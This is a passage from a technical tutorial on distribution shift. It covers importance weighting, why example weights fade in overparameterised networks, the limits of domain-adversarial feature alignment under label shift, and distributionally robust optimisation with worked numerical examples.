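A few large weights can make the weighted average very noisy. If the losses are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted mean has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$. An unweighted mean of $N$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

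$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 1,000 wildlife pictures have an effective sample size of 265. If 999 of them had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size would be 4.

The effective sample size can be high even when the source lacks part of the target entirely. If the source had no night pictures, every day picture would get the same weight, 0.4, and the effective sample size would be 1,000. The average weight would show the problem, because it should be close to 1. An average of 0.4 means that the source covers only 40% of the target.

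With high-dimensional inputs, overlap can fail because of trivial differences. If each hospital prints its own mark on its scans, a classifier can separate source from target perfectly, even when the lungs look alike. To avoid this, *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the weights from a representation that keeps only what is relevant to the label in the source. It proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this gives a lower expected target risk than weighting on the raw inputs. A more ambitious approach trains the representation itself to have a similar distribution in both environments.

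Another remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the wildlife example raises the effective sample size from 265 to 714, but lowers the night pictures' share of the total weight from 60% to 29%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that practitioners usually choose the exponent with an information criterion or weighted cross-validation, and criticises this approach because the final prediction doesn't account for the uncertainty in that choice. For supervised learning in general, Lipton and colleagues suggest that the biased unweighted model may be better than a weighted one with high variance.

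### Conditional shift

Choosing between the two kinds of weighting depends on an assumption that unlabelled data may not be able to test. Suppose the pneumonia model's flag is the only thing we can observe about a patient. In the source, 67% of flagged patients and 5% of the others had pneumonia. Under covariate shift, these percentages carry over to the target, so a target with 45% of patients flagged has a pneumonia rate of 33%. Under label shift, the same unlabelled data gave a rate of 50%.

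With richer inputs, one can sometimes reject label shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source by the estimated label weights and checking whether the reweighted inputs resemble the target's. If they differ by more than sampling error, the label-shift assumption is wrong. But passing the check does not rule out a conditional shift. A small labelled sample from the target is much more informative. With 100 diagnosed target patients, the estimated pneumonia rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 33% from 50%.

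### When weighting removes a spurious feature

Weighting can remove a spurious correlation if the source contains counterexamples and the correlation is absent from the target. In a simplified version of Waterbirds, half the birds in both the source and the target are waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of source images and 50% of target images. Mismatched images get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0.53, so the background no longer predicts the bird in the weighted data.

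Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to 190 for every 1,000 images. The weights are also easy to get wrong. Each type of bird and each background is as common in the source as in the target, so a linear classifier that uses bird and background as separate features would give every image a weight of 1. To estimate the weights correctly, the classifier has to use the combination of the two. Someone with group labels could compute the weights from group frequencies instead.

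Reweighting can't help if the training data contains no counterexamples. In the COVID-19 datasets where each source supplied only one label, the positive source had no negative images to upweight. And if the spurious correlation is stronger in the target than in the training data, correct weights will make the model rely on the spurious feature more.

Weighting also fails under the conditional shift in Colored MNIST. Weights that depend only on the image do not change the probability of the label given the image, so the best classifier still relies on colour. Weights that depend only on the label have almost no effect, because label frequencies barely differ between environments.

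### Flexible models need weights less

Under covariate shift, weighting matters mainly for misspecified models, such as a straight line fitted to $Y = X^2$. If source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and target inputs between 1 and 2, the line that best fits the source has a slope of 2 and a mean squared error of 0.089 on the target. Weighting the source to match the target gives a slope of 3 and an error of 0.0056, 16 times lower. But a model that can fit a parabola finds the right curve with or without weights, and if the data were noisy, weighting would discard half of the examples that could help average out the noise.

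Shimodaira proved the general version for large samples. The density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is well specified. For moderate samples, the best weights fall between these two. As Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, the true parameters of a well-specified model have the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so they also have the highest average over any distribution of inputs.

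### Why the weights fade in large networks

A neural network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, so it is unclear what example weights would change. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, while networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

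The researchers flipped 5% of the training labels to test whether the weights had little effect only because cats and dogs are distinguishable, which would repeat the point about well-specified models. The flipped labels make perfect prediction impossible on new data. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

The cause lies in the shape of the loss. Under the exponential loss, an example with margin $m$ and weight 256 contributes

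$$256\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 5.5)}$$

so the weight is equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from the margin. Once a network separates the training data, gradient descent keeps reducing the loss by making all the margins larger. When they reach the hundreds, 5.5 hardly matters. In a linear model, the weighted and ordinary losses therefore lead to the same max-margin classifier.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the first formal account of the effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, which covers most DRO methods. Their argument for linear regression is that every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. If there are more parameters than examples, and the inputs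 are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so training reaches the same solution whatever the weights. They proved a similar result for very wide networks, and found that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data significantly worse.

### What restores their effect

These theorems describe the end of training, which many networks never reach. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle in BERT, a language model usually fine-tuned for 3 or 4. Stopping early therefore preserves some of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty does too, because it keeps the parameters small and stops the margins from growing, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, does not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the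 L2 and dropout results. With early stopping or an L2 penalty, however, the strength of the correction depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and nobody has a principled way to match these to the weights.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses the early phase of training in a simplified model of a network. Common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones. Without weights, the model takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the slowest distinction takes at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the fastest, however large $R$ is. Training reaches the same end point with or without the weights. The model gives every training example its own freely adjustable representation, so it describes how training proceeds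 but not how well the network does on new data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, changed the loss instead. If it falls as $1/m$ rather than $e^{-m}$, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. They tested the idea on 2% of the CelebA training set, using test data with equal numbers from each group. These are the average accuracies:

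| Loss | Training | No weights | Standard weights | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Past zero training error | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Cross-entropy | Stopped early | – | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Slowly falling loss | Past zero training error | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Slowly falling loss | Stopped early | – | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The new loss makes the weights matter, but stopping early with ordinary cross-entropy improved accuracy more. Among models trained to zero error, discarding examples from the larger groups gave 72.1% accuracy on the worst group (with a standard error of 8.6 points), compared with 53.3% for a tuned, weighted version of the new loss and 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Discarding examples did not help in a second experiment with ten cats for every dog.

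Weights also remain useful when someone retrains only a network's last layer, because that layer often has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that the usual weight, the ratio of the class frequencies, is then too small. For two Gaussian classes and squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

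$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the frequencies of the rare and common class, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. With 2.5 examples per feature or fewer, no finite weight is large enough.

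To apply the formula to real images, Stromberg and colleagues used a rough rule, counting only the few directions that held 99% of the variation in the features. The formula then predicted the best weight well for telling planes from trucks, but less accurately for hair type in CelebA. In their theory, weighting gives a lower error than discarding examples from the common class, whereas the CelebA result for networks trained to zero error was the reverse. The results differ because the last layer in their theory cannot fit all the data, so the weights still affect which errors it makes.

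## Making features look alike across environments

Importance weighting needs labelled source examples of every kind of input that occurs in the target. Black-and-white digits and digits drawn over colour photographs have no images in common, so no weights can turn one set into the other. A person can still read both, because the shapes are the same. This suggests training a network whose features have the same distribution in the source and the target, and a classifier that predicts labels from those features. If the classifier does well in the source, one might expect it to do well in the target too, since the features look the same.

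### The adaptation bound

The usual justification is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in versions of 2007 and 2010. In the form given by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, every model $f$ in a set $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$R_T(f) \;\leq\; R_S(f) + d(S, T) + \lambda$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates in the source and the target. The distance $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the set, between how often the two models disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the set can achieve.

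To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the model with the lowest joint error. On a target example, $f$ can be wrong only if $f^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_T(f)$ is at most $R_T(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus $d(S,T)$. In the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_S(f) + R_S(f^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

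If the source error is 5%, the distance is 0.10 and the joint error is 2%, the target error is at most 17%. Estimating the source error requires only labelled source data, and estimating the distance requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains. The joint error depends on target labels, which are unavailable in this setting.

The distance also depends on the set of models. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the distance is zero for any two domains if the set contains only the two constant models. If the set contains every possible classifier, the distance equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A smaller set reduces the distance but may leave no model that predicts the label well, which raises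 $\lambda$.

### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known method based on this bound is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. Its feature extractor turns an input into a representation, its label classifier predicts the label from that representation, and its domain classifier predicts whether the input came from the source or the target.

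The domain classifier gives an estimate of the distance between the domains. With equal numbers of source and target examples, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P_T(\text{answers "target"}) - P_S(\text{answers "target"})\big)$$

An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the two probabilities differ by 0.6. An accuracy of 50% means either that they are equal or that the domain classifier is too weak to detect the difference.

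Each training step goes as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes representations for a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label classifier predicts the labels of the source inputs, which gives a loss $L_y$.
3. The domain classifier predicts the origin of all the inputs, which gives a loss $L_d$.
4. The label classifier changes its parameters to reduce $L_y$, and the domain classifier changes its own to reduce $L_d$.
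5. The feature extractor changes its parameters $\theta$ to reduce $L_y$ and increase $L_d$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on alignment. The minus sign before $\alpha$ is the only unusual part. Ganin and colleagues implemented it with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\alpha$ during backpropagation. Ordinary training software can then update all three parts in one pass. The domain classifier is no longer needed after training.

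Other methods replace the domain classifier with a formula for the distance between two sets of features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the features, the Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, and CORAL compares covariances. They all penalise differences between the feature distributions, so most of the problems below apply to them too.

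Alignment can work well. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to transfer between MNIST and USPS, a set of digits from postal envelopes. DANN raised average target accuracy from 77.2% without adaptation to 93.2%. On VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 61.9%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best test accuracies from any point in training, and identifying that point requires target labels.

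### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

Alignment alone doesn't guarantee a low target error, because a constant representation has the same distribution in every environment. Requiring a low source error rules that case out, since no classifier can do well on a constant. Zhao and colleagues showed that alignment and a low source error together are still not enough, using a counterexample with one input variable.

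Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 3/2. A rule that labels inputs positive only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain.

A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input aligns the domains perfectly, since both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the source positives lie above 1/2 and the target positives lie below it, so any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's source and target error rates therefore sum to exactly 1, and a classifier with no source errors misclassifies the entire target.

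A representation that maps a target input $x$ to $2 - x$ instead of $x - 1$ would have worked. The target is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its positives now lie above 1/2, as in the source. Both representations have the same source error and the same distance between domains, so nothing in the training objective favours $2 - x$, even though its target error is 0% and that of $x - 1$ is 100%.

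The adaptation bound still holds in this example because $\lambda$ depends on the representation. On the raw inputs, with intervals as the models, the distance is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0. After the bad transformation, the distance is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound on the target error is useless in both cases. Johansson and colleagues proved that a representation can never increase the distance or reduce $\lambda$. Arjovsky and colleagues object that people who use the bound to justify alignment often treat $\lambda$ as a constant.

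A second example from Johansson and colleagues is closer to the problem of spurious features. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when the second input is positive. The two inputs always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each input on its own has the same distribution in both domains, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. A network that keeps only the second input classifies every target example correctly, while one that keeps only the first gets every one wrong. The raw data satisfy the covariate shift assumption, but keeping only the first input produces a conditional shift.

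Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, express the problem as an equation. Let $f_S$ be the best predictor for the source on a given representation. Imagine a mixed domain $M$ with the target's features, but with labels that depend on those features as they do in the source. Then

$$R_T(f_S) = R_S(f_S) + \underbrace{R_M(f_S) - R_S(f_S)}_{\text{different features}} + \underbrace{R_T(f_S) - R_M(f_S)}_{\text{different labels for the same features}}$$

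Alignment makes the first difference zero. The second difference accounts for all of the target error in both counterexamples, and unlabelled target data provide no information about it.

Wu and colleagues also explain why alignment sometimes succeeds. They keep the source data from the two-input example but set the first input to zero throughout the target data. Only the second input now has the same distribution in both domains, so DANN uses it and finds the right rule. They think the same thing happens when a network transfers from MNIST to MNIST-M, in which the digits lie over colour photographs. The digit's shape is the only useful signal present in both, so a representation that aligns the domains has to use it. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on this task of over 55% accuracy with source data alone, over 80% with unlabelled target data, and over 95% with target labels.

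This condition is much harder to meet in the cow and camel problem. Every photograph shows both the landscape and the animal, and if the target has the same mix of landscapes as the source, the landscape features are already aligned.

### When the label frequencies differ

Alignment can also hurt performance on problems that ordinary training would solve. Suppose half the source examples and 90% of the target examples are positive, and nothing else differs. This is a pure label shift. If the classes are easy to separate, a classifier trained on the source makes no errors in the target.

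When the features are aligned, the classifier must predict each label at the same rate in both domains. If it makes no errors on the source, where 50% of examples are positive, it also predicts "positive" for 50% of the target. Since 90% of the target is positive, it misclassifies at least 40% of the target examples.

Arjovsky and colleagues use this example in an appendix, but they print a maximum accuracy of 20%, and Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, repeats the figure. It cannot be right. Let $t$ be the share of the target that the classifier correctly calls positive. It misses a share $0.9 - t$ and raises false alarms on a share $0.5 - t$, so

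$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (0.9 - t) - (0.5 - t) = 2t - 0.4$$

At most 50% of the target is classified as positive, and at most 10% of it is negative, so $t$ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and the accuracy is between 40% and 60%. Their point still holds after the correction, because a method that should have helped has turned a perfect classifier into a poor one.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the labels differ at least as much between the domains as the features $Z$ do, then

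$$R_S + R_T \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

The argument compares the distributions of true and predicted labels in two domains. The distribution of predictions cannot differ more between domains than the distribution of the features they come from. Within a domain, the distance between the distributions of predicted and true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. So if the true label distributions differ more between domains than the feature distributions do, some of the predictions must be wrong.

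The bound is correct but weak. For label frequencies of 50% and 90%, the squared distance is 0.147, so with aligned features the two errors must sum to at least 0.07. The direct argument gives a stronger bound of 0.4. If the classifier predicts "positive" at a rate $r$ in both domains, its source error is at least $|r - 0.5|$ and its target error at least $|0.9 - r|$, which sum to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't the tightest possible. In their interval example, it is zero even though the errors sum to 1.

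Using total variation in place of the Jensen–Shannon distance in the same argument gives a simpler result:

$$R_S + R_T \;\geq\; \text{TV}(Y_S, Y_T) - \text{TV}(Z_S, Z_T)$$

For two classes, the first term on the right is the difference in the rate of positives between the domains, here 0.4. A classifier can be perfect in both domains only if the feature distributions stay at least 0.4 apart. A fall in the domain classifier's accuracy to 50% therefore doesn't show that adaptation has worked.

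Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on four transfer tasks between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. Digit frequencies differ across the three datasets. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so label frequencies may not be the only cause.

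Johansson and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using MNIST as both source and target and removing more and more digit classes from the target. Ordinary training should do well in this setup, since the source still covers everything in the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as the label frequencies in the source and target grew further apart. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

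They then froze DANN's feature extractor and fitted a new label classifier using target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the classifier fitted to the source was assigning them the wrong labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed that this happens because training matches the distributions by moving examples of classes common in the target onto the features of classes rare there.

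### The regression example

The two-environment regression has no classes, but alignment fails on it for a similar reason. Treat the environment with $s = 10$ as the source and the one with $s = 20$ as the target. A linear feature $aX_1 + bX_2$ has mean zero in both, and its variance is

$$s\left[(a+b)^2 + b^2\right] + b^2$$

The variance is the same at both values of $s$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a = b = 0$. The only aligned linear feature is therefore the constant zero, which cannot help predict $Y$. Alignment discards $X_1$, the cause of the label, because its spread differs between the environments, even though the rule that predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ is the same in both. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that methods that match feature distributions can enforce the wrong type of invariance.

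The restriction to linear features matters. $X_1$ is positive half the time in both environments, so its sign is an aligned feature, and it matches the sign of $Y$ 75% of the time. But the sign of $X_2$ is also aligned, and it matches the sign of $Y$ 93% of the time in the source. If we want to predict the sign of $Y$ and choose between these two features by source error, we pick the spurious one.

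Aligned features can also be misleading. Arjovsky's thesis uses a variant in which $X_1$ has mean $\mu$ and variance 1, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and $X_2$ is $\beta Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have $\mu = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\mu = 2$, $\beta = 20$. The feature $X_2 - 30X_1$ is Gaussian with mean −20 and variance 501 in both environments, so alignment would not force the representation to be constant, contrary to what the thesis states. The feature's covariance with $Y$ is −10 in the first environment and +10 in the second, so a model that learned to use it in one would get the sign of the relationship wrong in the other.

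### Alignment within each label

One option is to align the features separately for each label, so that source waterbirds look like target waterbirds and source landbirds look like target landbirds. A difference in label frequencies between source and target then does no harm by itself. But the target examples have no labels, so they cannot be grouped this way directly.

The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) gives its domain classifier the features multiplied by the model's predicted probability of each class, so the classifier can compare the domains within each predicted class. The problem of label frequencies remains. If the classifier cannot distinguish the domains from these products, the model's predictions still have the same distribution in both domains, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that the lower bound applies to CDAN too.

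Even with target labels, requiring alignment within each label can rule out a good feature. Suppose that, at each of two hospitals, 90% of people who test positive for a disease and 10% of those who test negative have it. Half the patients test positive at the first hospital, and 90% do at the second. Among people with the disease, 90% then test positive at the first hospital and 98.8% at the second, so the test fails the alignment condition even though the best prediction from each result is the same at both. Arjovsky and colleagues proved this more generally for discrete inputs and noisy labels. If only the input distribution changes, then for almost every such change no informative representation is aligned within each label.

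Tachet des Combes and colleagues made alignment within each label into an explicit assumption called generalised label shift. A representation $Z$ satisfies it if

$$P_S(Z \mid Y = y) = P_T(Z \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every label } y$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is unrealistic when one domain has drawings and the other has photographs. Generalised label shift assumes this only of the learned features. Under that assumption, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the source error on the worst class. For example, if a classifier misclassifies at most 5% of each class in the source, the two errors sum to at most 10%.

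To approximate this condition without target labels, the method reweights the source examples by label before aligning the features. If half the source and 90% of the target are positive, positive source examples get a weight of 1.8 and negative ones 0.2. This makes the weighted source 90% positive too, so perfect alignment no longer rules out a perfect classifier. After each pass through the data, the method re-estimates the weights from the confusion matrix, as in the correction for label shift, and averages them with the previous ones.

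They tested the method on the original datasets and on skewed versions, in which they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in several styles. These are the average target accuracies:

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted with the true label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
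| MNIST and USPS, skewed | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, skewed | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, skewed | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Skewing the labels removed most of DANN's advantage on VisDA and nearly all of it on Office-Home, and reweighting recovered much of what was lost. Reweighted DANN also beat DANN on all 100 further digit tasks with varying label frequencies, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in frequencies. This is good evidence that mismatched label frequencies are a major cause of DANN's failures. The improvement came almost entirely from weighting the domain classifier's loss. Weighting only that loss raised accuracy on the skewed digits from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the label classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%.

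Reweighting does not help with the interval counterexample. Half of each domain is positive, so the correct weights are all 1 and the method reduces to DANN. The alignment is perfect, but the source positives occupy one half of the interval and the target positives the other, which violates generalised label shift. The paper rules this out with the condition that each label has its own region of the representation and that this region is the same in both domains, but confirming this would require target labels.

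### Coverage and lost information

Johansson and colleagues question whether the distributions need to match at all. If half the source pictures and all the target pictures show night scenes, the two distributions are far apart, but the source contains everything needed to learn about the target. They propose a bound that penalises only the parts of the target that the source fails to cover:

$$R_T(f \circ \phi) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\ell(f(z), y)\big] + M\,d_{\text{supp}} + \eta$$

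Here $\phi$ is the representation and $z$ its value for one input. The first term is the source loss, weighted by the density ratio wherever the source density is above a chosen threshold and by 1 elsewhere. The second term is $M$, the largest possible loss, times the amount by which the target's probability exceeds the source's in regions where the source is sparse. This term is zero in the night-scene example, because the source has plenty of night scenes. The third term, $\eta$, measures how much more the information $\phi$ discards hurts prediction in the target than in the source.

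Like $\lambda$, $\eta$ cannot be computed without target labels. It is zero if the representation is invertible, meaning the input can be recovered from the features, but an invertible representation cannot make the source cover more of the target. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest a reconstruction loss, which penalises the network if it cannot rebuild the input from its features.

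Reconstruction should stop a network from discarding whole aspects of an image, but it doesn't single out the right alignment. In the interval example, the good and the bad representation each merge every source point with one target point, so the inputs are equally hard to rebuild from either. Reconstruction also rewards the network for keeping the background, which takes up most of the pixels in many photographs.

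### Tests with few target examples and spurious features

More recent experiments test alignment under less favourable conditions. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, compares several methods when unlabelled target images are scarce. These are the target accuracies of DANN and of a method based on maximum mean discrepancy, with 100 or 10 target images per class:

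| Transfer | Source only | DANN, 100 | DANN, 10 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.6% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| MNIST to USPS | 63.4% | 82.0% | 74.3% | 63.3% | 41.3% |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.4% | 74.8% | 51.1% | 57.6% | 32.1% |

With 100 images per class, DANN helped on all three tasks. With 10 per class, it was worse than no adaptation when transferring from USPS to MNIST, and the MMD method was worse on every task. A small sample represents the target distribution poorly, so the network may be aligning its features with chance patterns in that sample.

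The same paper tests the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. For each dataset, the smallest group is the target and the other three groups are the source. On Waterbirds, for example, the target contains only waterbirds on land.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
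| MMD | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| The paper's own method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, alignment mostly made results worse. The paper's explanation is that these methods align spurious attributes instead of the features that matter. The group sizes in Waterbirds show why that is likely in this test. The source excludes waterbirds on land, which leaves about 22% waterbirds and about 74% land backgrounds. The target contains only waterbirds on land, so both figures are 100%. A feature that identifies the bird therefore differs by 0.78 on average between source and target, and one that identifies the background by only 0.26, so the alignment penalty falls mainly on the core feature.

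But this is also an extreme label shift. A classifier with aligned features and no source errors would label 22% of the target birds as waterbirds, so its accuracy could not exceed 22% even if the backgrounds were uninformative. The results do not show how much of the damage comes from spurious correlation and how much from label frequencies. Testing on a target with both types of bird in the source's proportions, but with the backgrounds shuffled, would separate these effects. Alignment might even help there, because features that record both the bird and the background would no longer be aligned, while features that record only the bird would still match across environments.

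The paper's own method combines adaptation with robust optimisation. It fits ten classifiers to random subsamples of the source, uses a weighted mixture of their predictions as labels for the target images, and trains a model to withstand the worst mixture weights and small changes to the target features. It scores far higher than the other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the test can't show that it ignores backgrounds or gender, because the target contains a single class. A model that always answered "waterbird" would be 100% accurate. The researchers also tuned every method on a few labelled target examples, which could favour settings that make a model predict that class more often.

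On Colored MNIST, none of the methods without target labels exceeded 7.5%. A robust method that also trained on labelled target data reached 73.1%.

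## Choosing the distributions a robust model must withstand

Domain adaptation needs data from the target. Someone who has none, or who expects to use a model in several places, can instead decide which distributions the model might face and train it for the worst of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, define it by an objective that for prediction becomes

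$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set.

The objective depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. It reduces to ERM if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, and to the loss on the single worst example if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every reweighting of the training examples.

Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so such sets always include implausible cases. Machine learning researchers mostly use divergence balls, Wasserstein balls or mixtures of known groups.

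### Divergence balls

A divergence ball contains the distributions one can reach by reweighting the training data, up to a limit on how uneven the weights are. The simplest limit caps each example's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its original value, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.4 on five training examples. Each example starts with a weight of 0.2, so with $\alpha = 0.4$ the cap is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. The weighted average is highest when the two largest losses each get a weight of 0.5. The worst case is therefore $0.5 \times 2.4 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 1.7$, the average of the worst 40% of losses. The average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from finance.

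*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that avoids any search over distributions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here $(\ell - \eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. For any threshold and any permitted reweighting, the reweighted average loss is at most $\eta$ plus the reweighted average excess over $\eta$. No weight grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, so that excess is at most $1/\alpha$ times the average excess in the training data. The expression in braces is therefore never below the worst case, and equals it when $\eta$ is the smallest loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$. In the example, $\eta = 1.0$ gives $1.0 + 0.28/0.4 = 1.7$.

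This set is useful when nobody has recorded the groups. If a group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training data, multiplying its examples' weights by at most $1/\alpha$ and dropping all other examples gives the group's distribution. That distribution is therefore in the set, so the group's loss cannot exceed the CVaR. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this and a similar result for the $\chi^2$ ball, which limits half the average squared difference between each example's relative weight and 1. A ball of radius $\tfrac12(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ includes every group with a share of at least $\alpha$.

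The price is that these sets include much else besides the groups. Suppose that the first, third and fifth of the five examples belong to group A and the other two to group B, so the smaller group has a share of 0.4. These are the worst cases over different sets:

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case weights | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Mixtures of A and B | 0.33, 0, 0.33, 0, 0.33 | 0.93 |
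| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.70 |
| $\chi^2$ ball, radius for $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0, 0, 0, 0.23, 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Every reweighting | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.40 |

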